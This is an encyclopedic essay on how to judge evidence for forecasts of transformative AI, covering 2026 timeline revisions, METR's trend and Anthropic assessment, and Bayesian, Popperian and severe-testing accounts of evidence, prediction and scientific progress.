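# Standards of evidence for forecasting transformative AI and other disputed technological milestones

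## Transformative AI and the dispute over evidence

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The term specifies the effect but not the kind of machine that produces it. Holden Karnofsky set out the definition for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He wanted it to be broader than the older terms, so that a system could count even if it lacked many human abilities. Luke Muehlhauser later wrote for the same foundation, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it. Forecasts for this and related milestones now range from 2027 to mid-century and beyond, and the people who study the question disagree about what would count as evidence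 for any of these dates.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, though definitions differ. Researchers who survey AI scientists ask instead about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and about the full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than humans. Although these two terms sound almost alike, the median dates in a 2023 survey of AI researchers were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites this gap as a warning about wording. It also distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is widely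 used, and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

A forecast attaches a probability to a dated event, such as a 20 per cent chance that AGI, on some stated definition, will exist before 2030. A scenario describes one way things could go. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025 and which follows AI from that year to superintelligence in 2027. They described the course of events they thought most likely, but their median dates were later, so they could set the scenario in 2027 and still think a later arrival more likely than not. A target is a date that an organisation works towards. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), describes human-level AGI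 as a concrete target for many of the largest AI organisations over the next decade. A forecast can also become a target. Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, began as an observation. Semiconductor firms then planned around it, each expecting its rivals to keep to the curve, which helped make it true.

### Four kinds of evidence

People who argue for a date, near or far, cite measured trends, models, expert judgement, and arguments from history or theory. They often cite trends measured by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time, and it found that this "time horizon" doubled roughly every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Forecasting models use equations to turn measurements and assumptions into a date. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors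 model, for instance, compared the computing power that developers could expect to have with estimates of what the human brain uses, and it gave a median around 2050. Expert judgement comes from surveys of AI researchers, standing panels, prediction markets and superforecasters, people with high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Sarma and colleagues recount that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after the first factories adopted electricity, which suggests slow change. A theoretical argument for fast change is that AI able to do AI research would speed up its own improvement.

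### Why this is harder than an election

Elections are relatively easy to forecast because they have a date, rules for counting the votes, a long record of earlier results and public polls. Chess ratings are easier still, because a fixed formula computes them from published results. AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions of this sort, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026). How quickly that success fades on other kinds of question is still unknown. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if one party wins, and they did significantly worse.

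Transformative AI has never happened, so forecasters have no base rate to start from and no record of right and wrong forecasts of it. Skill at predicting next year's AI test scores may or may not carry over to predicting transformative AI.

The disputed definition of AGI also makes it hard to judge how close current systems are to it, because they are expert at some tasks and poor at others. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a system that outperforms people in 80 per cent of domains. It could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on which domains make up the other 20 per cent.

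Much of the best data is also private. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that four METR researchers spent eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026 at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They concluded that AI development there was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from the AI models themselves. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of the redacted material also had several plausible readings. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating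 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. That may well be a good reason, but it leaves outsiders unable to retrace how a careful group reached its conclusion. METR takes no money from AI companies but depends on them for access.

An error in an estimated growth rate compounds over time. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of "effective compute", the computing power available to AI after allowing for better algorithms, by multiplying yearly factors of 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. At that rate, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold in ten years. If the yearly factor were 5 instead, it would grow about ten-million-fold, a thousand times less. Genewein and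 colleagues warn that with growth like this, a mean or median forecast may not be very informative for decision-makers.

### Forecasts in late 2026

METR's assessment, published on 5 November, prompted a round of revised forecasts. The largest revision came five days later from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI researchers alone than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. All of them now think this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. Less than three months earlier Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest on the team,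 had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50 per cent.

They reached the new dates by several methods, most of which give dates between early 2027 and the middle of 2028. The methods' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures. METR said it would not be surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times.

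Others read the same news more cautiously. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of the superhuman researcher arriving in 2027 at under 50 per cent, "but not so far under", and worries that some people now treat a possibility as the baseline. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI, using a measure similar to METR's main one, had found that its own models' progress had sped up only slightly. The same article quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. His timeline is unusually short even among people who fear such outcomes.

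Forecasts of "AGI" differ by more than two decades. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026*, published on 8 October, with "AGI 2027" and did not define the term. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), compares this with the forecast from LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel's median forecast was 2050 for AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90 per cent of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel answered in April and May, half a year before METR's report, so timing may explain some of the gap. Nobody can tell how much of the gap is real disagreement, because only LEAP specified what it was forecasting. Genewein and colleagues are less definite, writing that AGI may come within a decade or sooner, and that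 it may also turn out to be a "normal technology" with effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone.

None of these is quite a forecast of transformative AI. A superhuman researcher inside one company would not yet have changed society, and people disagree about whether it soon would.

### The quarrel over standards

Critics of the near dates say that the case for them rests on stories and untested models. A scenario is persuasive because each event seems to follow from the one before, but a writer can make a different ending equally persuasive, so readers can't tell from the plot what will happen. The critics compare the models to budgets for a new railway, in which supporters and opponents use the same spreadsheet but supporters assume many passengers and opponents assume few. They also object to relying on trends in coding, because computers can check the answers to many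 coding tasks automatically. This helps AI improve quickly at those tasks, so progress there may reveal little about the rest of human work. These critics want the standard of evidence-based policy, meaning careful studies that have withstood criticism and replication, with an especially high bar for so large a claim.

The forecasters' own writings give this some support. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted to "huge weaknesses" in their method, which used METR's time horizons to predict when coding would be automated. They could not say what time horizon would amount to full automation, or whether any finite one would. Their forecasts also change quickly. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 after a single quarter.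 In November the team inferred from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, although even their most aggressive distribution had put the chance of such a large speed-up that early at less than 4 per cent. A critic can fairly call that a failed model, but its error was to predict too slow a speed-up, which counts against the suspicion that the team exaggerates.

It is also too strong to call *AI 2027* "untested", because some of its dated predictions have been checked. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. With data up to July 2026, they raised the figure to about 75 per cent. They were grading their own work, and the test covers only the early, less dramatic part of the scenario, but most of its rivals have never been tested this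 way.

Defenders of the near dates also reply more generally that the critics apply no neutral criterion of evidence and hold AI forecasting to a higher standard than researchers in other fields apply to their own work. They say peer review cannot be the criterion, because projects to repeat published findings have had disappointing results. Medical researchers learn from mice and cell cultures that only roughly resemble patients, and few people would say that these studies provide no evidence. On this view, a trend in AI ability is limited evidence and deserves limited weight. The critics answer that they meant survival under scrutiny, not peer review, and they doubt that the influential forecasts have had much scrutiny. Sarma and colleagues, who take forecasting seriously, agree on that narrower point. They note that single teams or individuals usually build these models, and that independent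 researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results.

The critics and the defenders disagree partly about what counts as "evidence". The critics reserve the word for findings that have met a certain standard, while the defenders use it for anything that should change a probability estimate. Even if they agreed on a definition, they would still disagree about how relevant success at coding is to the rest of the economy, and about who has the burden of proof when waiting also has downsides.

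The recent record has not settled the dispute either. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with progress over the previous 18 months and found that nearly everyone had underestimated it, superforecasters most of all. That counts against dismissing forecasts of fast progress as hype. But most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, which matters a good deal when the milestone is a change in society. Sarma and colleagues see such disputes as signs of what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called a pre-paradigmatic field, one whose members share no standards for what counts as evidence. If they are right, more data may not settle the dispute.

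They propose using forecasts more for preparation than for prediction. Military planners prepare for plausible and serious contingencies, such as a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how probable they are. Applied to AI, this means preparing for a range of futures and naming in advance the observations that would force a rethink, such as AI systems that finish software projects of several weeks on their own or automate more than half of AI research. Mowshowitz, who is much more alarmed, similarly advises against plans that need more time than 2027 allows and plans that fail if nothing decisive happens that year.

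With this approach, planners do not have to agree on exact dates. Somebody still has to make a rough forecast, however, when deciding which futures are plausible enough to justify spending money on them. The date also still matters. Some forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expect AGI within one to four years, and Sarma and colleagues concede that if those forecasters are right, AGI may arrive before much of the preparation the review recommends can be completed.

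## What makes an observation count as evidence

People who use "evidence" for anything that should change a probability follow a tradition that goes back to Thomas Bayes, whose essay on chance was published in 1764, after his death. Critics of near-term forecasts are closer to philosophers who hold that a claim gains support only by surviving a test it could well have failed. Both traditions have exact rules, and applying them to AI forecasts settles part of the dispute.

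### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

A Bayesian starts with a prior, the probability that a person gives a hypothesis before seeing the new observation. The next step is to ask how probable the observation would be if the hypothesis were true, and how probable if it were false. The first figure divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. The rule is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that a 20 per cent chance becomes odds of 1 to 4:

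new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

*Bayes' Theorem* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that the likelihood ratio measures how much more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Doctors calculate the same ratio when they divide a test's true positive rate by its false positive rate.

Suppose a forecaster gives odds of 1 to 4 that AGI will arrive before a stated year ("early") rather than after it or never ("late"). A well-known benchmark then becomes saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum to be distinguished. The forecaster thinks this had a probability of 0.9 if the date is early and 0.6 if it is late, because AI would probably have got that far either way. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 4 and the probability of an early date rises from 20 to 27 per cent. Now suppose instead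 that AI agents complete a research project of several months without help, and that the forecaster gives this a probability of 0.6 if the date is early and 0.1 if it is late. The ratio is 6, so the odds become 6 to 4 and the probability rises from 20 to 60 per cent. The research project is much stronger evidence than the saturated benchmark, even though it was less likely if the date is early, because its probability is so much lower if the date is late.

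The same figures determine what the forecaster should conclude if the result does not occur. Had the benchmark stayed unsaturated, the relevant probabilities would have been 0.1 and 0.4, and the chance of an early date would have dropped from 20 to about 6 per cent. Had the research result not appeared, the chance would have dropped only to 10 per cent. An easy benchmark is therefore more informative when AI fails it than when AI passes. A forecaster who would not have lowered the estimate after a failure has no grounds for raising it after a success.

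A forecaster can multiply the likelihood ratios of separate observations only if the observations are independent given the hypothesis. Four saturated benchmarks with a ratio of 1.5 each would then give a combined ratio of about 5 and raise the forecaster's probability from 20 to 56 per cent. Benchmarks that the same model saturates in the same month are hardly independent.

Bayes' rule also lets people state a burden of proof as a number. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky treated the common reaction that such forecasts are "too wild" as a claim about the prior. One of the priors he considered came from a report by Open Philanthropy, which he then helped to run. The report imagined a person who had gone into isolation when work on AI began in 1956, and who had since learned only how much effort had gone into it and that it had not yet succeeded. The report's best guess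 for such a person was an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100. Karnofsky himself put the chance of AI that could automate scientific progress by 2100 at about two-thirds. Moving from 20 per cent to two-thirds takes a likelihood ratio of 8, which a few good observations could supply.

He also considered a much lower prior. Only one century can be the most important in history, so a sceptic might start by giving this one a chance of one in a thousand. Karnofsky put the chance at 15 to 30 per cent, and moving from one in a thousand to even 15 per cent takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 180. Two people with such different priors could interpret every benchmark the same way and still disagree about the forecast.

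### Evidence that both camps expected

If an observation is equally probable under both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The usual example is AI's small effect on GDP so far, which most forecasters in Todd's comparison had expected. If people who expect an early date and people who expect a late one gave this outcome about the same high probability, it should not change either group's forecast. Sceptics can't cite it as a refutation of an early date, and those who expect an early date can't count it as support just because they can explain it.

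The likelihood ratio cannot be exactly 1, however. If small effects were neutral evidence, a sudden leap in growth would have been neutral too, and nobody believes that. Suppose a leap by now had a 5 per cent chance if the date is early and a 1 per cent chance if it is late. A leap would then have multiplied the odds of an early date by five. Its absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 divided by 0.99, which lowers the forecaster's probability of an early date from 20 per cent to a little over 19, a negligible change for most purposes.

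The choice of those figures is debatable. Karnofsky found it reasonable to expect growth to speed up before AI transformed the economy. He counted the lack of any speed-up as evidence, and it made him especially sceptical of dates up to 2036. But his main answer was that growth has accelerated over most of economic history, so the steady growth of the last two centuries may be a blip.

The disagreement comes from lumping different early-date views together. Some people expect AI to spread through the economy for years before the milestone, and others expect it to automate research inside a few companies first, with little effect on GDP until late. Suppose the forecaster splits the 20 per cent equally between these two views, and gives small effects on GDP so far a probability of 0.3 on the gradual view and 0.95 on both the sudden view and the late-date view. The gradual view then falls from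 10 to about 3 per cent, the sudden view rises slightly to 11, and the early date as a whole falls from 20 to 14. On these figures, GDP is evidence against an early date, mainly against the gradual view. Before calling GDP neutral, a forecaster needs to know what the early-date camp had predicted, preferably from something they wrote at the time.

### What a forecast forbids

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that supporting observations were too easy to find. He complained that followers of Freud could explain any behaviour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* retells his example of a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dives in to save it. A psychoanalyst could attribute the first act to repression and the second to sublimation, so neither could count against the theory. (Later scholars, notably Adolf Grünbaum, have replied that Freud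 did name observations that would refute him.) Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, implied that the sun would bend passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, at least twice what Newton's theory implied. The astronomers who measured the bending during the 1919 eclipse could have found that Einstein was wrong.

Popper concluded that a scientific theory rules certain things out. The law of conservation of energy, for instance, amounts to the claim that there are no perpetual motion machines. In later work quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he also wanted researchers to agree beforehand which observations would refute a theory.

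By this standard, "AI will transform society one day" is not a testable forecast, because however many years pass without a transformation, one may still come later. Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, made the same point about coin tosses. Nobody can refute the claim that tails will turn up again at some point, because it may take any number of tosses. The claim becomes refutable once it limits that number. A deadline does the same for an AI forecast, provided that the terms are also clear. Benaich's "AGI 2027" has a date but no definition, so at the end of 2027 people will be able to argue either that it came true or that it did not. By the same logic, a sceptic who says that AI will *never* do some well-defined task takes a bigger risk than an enthusiast who says that it eventually will, since a single success refutes the sceptic.

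A forecast that rules out more outcomes is also less probable. "AGI will arrive in 2029" rules out far more than "AGI will arrive before 2100". Popper counted this in favour of the bolder claim, because he thought science learns most from theories that could easily turn out to be false. He also denied that evidence could ever make a theory probable. If a theory survived a test, researchers could only keep it for the time being. That is hard to accept for someone deciding how much to spend on preparing for AGI in 2029, because they need some idea of how likely it is to arrive then.

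Another of Popper's objections applies directly to AI timelines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguished conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will follow") from prophecies that Y will simply happen. Astronomers can prophesy eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, but human society is neither. He also warned against treating trends as laws, since trends can stop when conditions change, and argued that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge. An AI timeline is a prophecy about society that usually extends a trend and depends on discoveries nobody has made yet.

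This is a strong objection to stating a date as a certainty. It seems weaker against a probability, because a forecaster can estimate how often advances come without knowing what the next one will be. Forecasters can also take part of Popper's advice and state their conditions, as Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues did when they made their forecast for 2027 conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development. Such a condition can later become an excuse for a wrong forecast, unless somebody has already written down what would count as deliberate slowing.

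### Severe tests

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo has turned Popper's idea into a requirement for judging evidence. In *Severe Testing*, a talk about failed replications in science, Mayo (2019) gave the minimal version: people who keep a conjecture after doing little or nothing that would have refuted it have not tested it severely. In a later paper with the same main title, Mayo (2025) gives the full requirement, which is that the data must agree with the claim and that the claim would very likely have done worse on the test if it were false. She stresses that severity measures how well people have probed a claim, not how probable the claim is.

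The graded predictions of *AI 2027* show how the requirement works. The graders found that AI progress in 2025 moved at three-quarters of the scenario's pace. If progress had stalled that year, the figure would have been far lower, so the claim that progress would continue quickly has passed a fairly severe test. The claim that superintelligence comes soon afterwards has not passed such a test, because the graders could easily have found the same figure even if superintelligence were another fifteen years away.

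Mayo mainly objects to calling evidence strong because a large likelihood ratio favours one hypothesis over one rival. Her example, borrowed from her opponents, is a single white swan. It refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, so the likelihood ratio in favour of "90 per cent of swans are white" is infinite. Yet the swan hardly tests the 90 per cent figure, because it is also consistent with 30 or 60 per cent. The ratio is misleading here because the two hypotheses do not cover all the possibilities.

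Arguments about AI often compare only two views when a third also predicts the evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives 10 per cent to rapid transformation, 45 per cent to a stall in AI progress, and 45 per cent to steady gains in ability with slow change in society. AI then gets much better at coding, which had a probability of 0.9 under the first and third views and 0.05 under a stall. The improvement is 18 times as likely under rapid transformation as under a stall. But the probability of rapid transformation rises only from 10 to 17 per cent, because most of the probability lost by the stall goes to the view that society changes slowly. A forecaster who compared rapid transformation only with a stall would become far too confident in it.

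As the example suggests, a Bayesian can deal with the problem by listing more hypotheses, and Mayo says her complaint is about two-way comparisons, not all Bayesian reasoning. But the list is never complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* points out that usually nobody can calculate how probable the data would be if every listed theory were false. A theory's probability, when calculated from a list of known theories, is therefore an upper limit, because a theory nobody has thought of may explain the data better.

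Mayo also objects that a likelihood ratio alone leaves out how hard someone searched for the result. Researchers in one study compared many features of infant care, such as nursing and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting, and found some high correlations. With so many comparisons, chance alone would probably have produced a few. AI has hundreds of benchmarks, which creates the same risk. If twenty of them were progressing at a steady rate, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of appearing to accelerate through noise, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one appeared to. A careful Bayesian who knew about all twenty would treat that benchmark's chart as the most striking of twenty, which is much weaker evidence than the same chart considered alone. A reader who saw only that chart could not make this correction.

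### Prediction and accommodation

When a theory fits a fact, it accommodates the fact if someone built the theory to fit it, and predicts the fact otherwise. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether prediction supports a theory more strongly than accommodation does. William Whewell held that a theory cannot correctly predict something surprising by chance. John Stuart Mill thought such successes were suited to impressing the ignorant, and John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary".

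*Prediction versus Accommodation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher that supports giving a theory more credit for predicting data than for fitting data already known. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, recites the results, and adds that the hundredth toss will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results before the first toss, including heads for the hundredth, and gets the first 99 right. Both now hold the same theory about the same data, but most people would trust only the second person. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is one in 2 to the power of 99, so this person far more likely has some reliable method.

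A theory built to fit known results deserves some distrust because its author may have fudged or overfitted it. For example, when chemists found that some substances gain weight as they burn, defenders of phlogiston, the substance that burning supposedly released, proposed that it had negative weight. Overfitting means adjusting a model so closely to past data that it reproduces the data's random errors. Someone who tries enough curves on a few years of AI progress will find one that fits well and puts a milestone in whatever year they like. Registering a prediction in advance prevents the forecaster from adjusting it to fit the results that will test it.

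Accommodation can still be good evidence. Colin Howson imagined drawing a large number of tickets from an urn, counting the black ones, and then proposing that the urn holds about that proportion of black tickets. The data support this hypothesis very well, even though he based it on them. Mayo gives the example of calculating a class's average test score. The claim about the average comes entirely from the scores, and it could hardly fit them if it were false. Timing alone does not determine whether a theory predicted or accommodated an observation. Astronomers knew about Mercury's odd orbit long before Einstein explained it, but many philosophers count it as a prediction because he had not used it to construct his theory.

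John Worrall's account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains most of these cases. Theories often leave a quantity open, and researchers use data to fill it in. The wave theory of light, for example, doesn't specify the wavelength of the light from a sodium lamp. Physicists can calculate it from the pattern of light and dark bands that the light makes after passing through two slits. The bands are good evidence for that wavelength if light is a wave, but they give little support to the wave theory itself, because the physicists assumed it in their calculation. Howson's urn example doesn't have this problem, because nobody doubts the assumptions about random drawing.

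METR's trend resembles the lamp more than the urn. The data support its seven-month doubling time on the assumption that time horizons grow exponentially. Estimating the doubling time from those data cannot show that exponential growth will continue. Later data could show this, because a forecaster could predict the values beforehand and be wrong. Similarly, if someone now adjusts a model to match the speed-up that METR reported at Anthropic, the match will not be evidence for the model.

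Registering a forecast in advance is a limited safeguard. A forecaster who registers the prediction that AI will keep improving takes almost no risk of being wrong. Rubin (2025) argues that preregistration does not make it easier to judge how severe a test is in Popper's sense, nor in Mayo's when researchers may depart from their plan, because each departure raises the chance of a false positive by an unknown amount. A similar problem arises when a forecaster registers a question and later reinterprets its wording.

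The strength of a forecaster's record as evidence also depends on how many people were making predictions. Ten correct calls on even-odds questions look impressive, since a guesser has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of making them. But if a thousand people guess, there is a 62 per cent chance that at least one will get all ten right, and interviewers will probably choose that person. The record is much stronger evidence if someone singled out the forecaster before the results were known.

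### Likelihoods without frequencies

The figures in the worked examples have no particular source, which is the main weakness of the Bayesian method here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people with different priors can still agree on a likelihood if they know an objective probability, know how often such results occur when the hypothesis is true, or can deduce the result from the hypothesis. A doctor can count how many patients with a disease test positive, but there is no set of worlds in which AGI came early that we could check for agents that finished long research projects.

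Small changes in these judgements can change a forecast considerably. In the example of the research project, the forecaster gave the result a probability of 0.1 if AGI comes late, which raised the chance of an early date from 20 to 60 per cent. With a probability of 0.3, the chance would rise only to 33 per cent, and with 0.05 it would rise to 75. Reasonable people could defend any of the three probabilities. Forecasters who report only "60 per cent" hide this uncertainty, so it is better to give a range for the likelihood ratio and carry it through the calculation.

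Bayesians often reply that strong evidence eventually swamps differences in people's priors, which is true when the hypotheses make sharply different predictions and results keep coming in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that priors matter most while the evidence remains weak, which is roughly the situation with transformative AI. Working through the arithmetic still helps people see where they differ. Two forecasters at 20 and 70 per cent may find that they have similar priors and disagree about a single likelihood, which they can then debate.

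### Blaming a side assumption

Researchers cannot test a forecast in isolation. To derive a prediction from a theory, they also need assumptions about their instruments, the conditions and much else, so when the prediction fails they can blame one of those assumptions instead of the theory. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem and the American philosopher W. V. Quine. If astronomers used Einstein's theory to predict the orbit of Mercury and their measurements disagreed, either the theory or the telescope could be at fault.

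Both sides of the AI debate can use side assumptions to explain a failed prediction. If AI does not automate coding by a forecast date, the forecaster can say that chips ran short, that a government stepped in, or that companies have such systems but are keeping them private. If AI passes a test that a sceptic had called out of reach, the sceptic can say that the answers leaked into the training data, or that the test never measured real understanding. Any of these explanations might be true, so it would be a mistake to refuse to hear them.

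Popper judged an excuse for a failed prediction by whether it led to new predictions that could fail. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two of his cases. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws implied, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, calculated where it had to be, and found Neptune in 1846. When capitalism failed to collapse as Marx had predicted, some of his followers blamed counter-revolutionaries without specifying which actions they meant or what to expect next. The same test helps with explanations of AI results and missed forecasts. If a shortage of chips delayed a forecast, figures for chip deliveries should show the shortage, and progress should pick up once it ends. If leaked answers explain a high score, the model should do worse on new questions of the same difficulty.

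The Bayesian remedy is similar. Changing a side assumption can reverse a likelihood ratio, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. People therefore need separate evidence for the assumption and should not choose it because it supports the hypothesis they favour.

Neither remedy is automatic. The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that if nobody had found Neptune, astronomers would have blamed the atmosphere or hidden asteroids before they blamed Newton's theory. Astronomers made a similar decision about the eclipse of 1919. One set of photographs from Brazil appeared to contradict Einstein, and they discarded it because the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo defends them, arguing that they had tested for the fault in the mirror. Another philosopher, Robert Hudson, thinks there were legitimate reasons to believe the photographs might have been reliable. Experts still disagree about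 this decision a century later, so quick agreement about why an AI forecast failed is unlikely.

### What a probability of 30 per cent rules out

Popper's demand that a forecast forbid something is hard to apply to probabilities. A forecaster who gives AGI a 30 per cent chance of arriving before 2030 has ruled out neither outcome. Similarly, if a supposedly fair coin comes up heads every time, people will in practice stop believing it is fair, but no finite run of heads contradicts that belief, because a fair coin can produce any run. Popper recognized this problem and thought it looked fatal to his own theory of science.

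He proposed that scientists agree to treat extremely improbable outcomes as if the hypothesis forbade them, and reject the hypothesis in practice when one occurs. This works well with large samples. If a forecaster gives 30 per cent to each of 100 independent events and 50 of them happen, the forecasts were almost certainly too low, because if they were right, 50 or more events would happen only about once in 45,000 times. With ten events, five or more would happen about 15 per cent of the time even if the forecasts were right, so five happening would be very little evidence that the forecasts were too low.

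The arrival of transformative AI is a single event. People can check whether, across a forecaster's other predictions, events given a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time. But this tests how well the forecaster assigns probabilities in general, and they may do worse on a question with no precedent.

A single outcome can still count heavily against a forecast that gave it a very low probability. For example, the AI Futures Project's most aggressive distribution gave a chance of less than 4 per cent to the early speed-up that the team later inferred. That distribution fails under a rule that rejects any model that gave less than 5 per cent to something that happened, though it might survive under a 1 per cent rule. Popper noted that physicists seldom need to worry about exactly where to draw such a line, because with enough particles almost any line gives the same verdict.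 With only one observation, the verdict can depend on the line, so a forecaster has to choose it before the result comes in.

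## New questions as a mark of progress

A forecaster who chooses a test in advance also commits to a question. But AI forecasters have changed their questions several times, and a critic may suspect that they do so whenever the old ones turn out badly for them. Researchers in established sciences also change their questions, and some physicists and philosophers regard a better question as an achievement in itself. If this view is right, AI forecasters may have made progress even though they still cannot agree on a date.

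### The case for counting questions

The best-known statement of this view comes from *The Evolution of Physics* (1938), a book for general readers by the physicists Einstein and Infeld. They argued that formulating a problem is often more essential than solving it, because the solution may need only mathematical or experimental skill. Raising new questions, they wrote, "requires creative imagination", and they counted it as a real advance. Economic Sociology's *Albert Einstein on the power of ideas and imagination in science* (2016) reprints the passage.

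In *Objective Knowledge* (1972), Popper reduced scientific inquiry to four steps. Researchers start with a problem, propose a tentative theory, eliminate errors by criticism and testing, and arrive at a new problem, which he hoped would be deeper than the old one. On this view, a failed forecast was worth making if people can learn from its failure what to ask next.

The philosopher Larry Laudan measured progress by problems solved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002) gives his formula for a theory's effectiveness: the empirical problems it solves minus the anomalies and conceptual problems it generates, all weighted by importance. For Laudan, an anomaly is a problem that the theory cannot solve but a rival can. A new question therefore adds nothing to a theory's effectiveness until somebody answers it, although people often cite Laudan in support of counting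 new questions as progress. The formula is also hard to apply. Newton's theory gives the position of Mars at any moment, and it is unclear whether that counts as one solved problem or infinitely many.

Philip Kitcher, in *The Advancement of Science* (1993), treated learning to ask more significant questions as a distinct kind of progress. Recognizing such progress requires some way to judge significance. Dellsén, writing during the pandemic in *The Noetic Approach*, remarks that progress on COVID-19 clearly mattered more than progress on misophonia, an obsessive preoccupation with noises such as other people's chewing, but he doubts that anyone can give a universally correct answer to how much more it mattered.

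Yafeng Shan goes furthest, arguing in *A New Functional Approach to Scientific Progress* (2019) that science progresses when researchers propose more useful problems together with their solutions. He criticized Kuhn and Laudan for treating problems as ready-made. In practice, researchers propose a rough problem, refine it, and turn it into specific problems they can work on. Shan's example is Charles Darwin, who asked in *On the Origin of Species* how the struggle for existence would act on variation. Nobody had put the question that way before, and it guided much of the later study of evolution.

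Shan (2022) argues in *The Functional Approach* that, to be useful, a way of defining and solving problems must be repeatable by other researchers and must give them a reliable framework for solving further problems and raising new ones, including in other disciplines. Gregor Mendel's experiments with peas meet this standard. Carl Correns repeated Mendel's procedure and accepted it, while W. F. R. Weldon could not reproduce the distinction between dominant and recessive traits and rejected the procedure. By then, most biologists had overlooked Mendel's paper for 35 years, so a field can fail to notice a good question for decades.

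### Questions as a means to progress

Shan (2022), in the *Introduction* to a book on the debate, summarises three rival accounts that define progress by what researchers end up with. For Alexander Bird, science progresses when knowledge accumulates, for Ilkka Niiniluoto when theories get closer to the truth, and for Finnur Dellsén when people understand the world better.

Bird's main objection to Kuhn and Laudan is that false solutions can accumulate as well as true ones. In the fourteenth century, Nicole Oresme believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds. A community that shared this belief could have raised and "solved" many problems about it without learning anything. Bird also argues that progress doesn't require a new way of asking or answering questions. He thinks the discovery of X-rays in 1895 was progress simply because physicists learned that X-rays existed.

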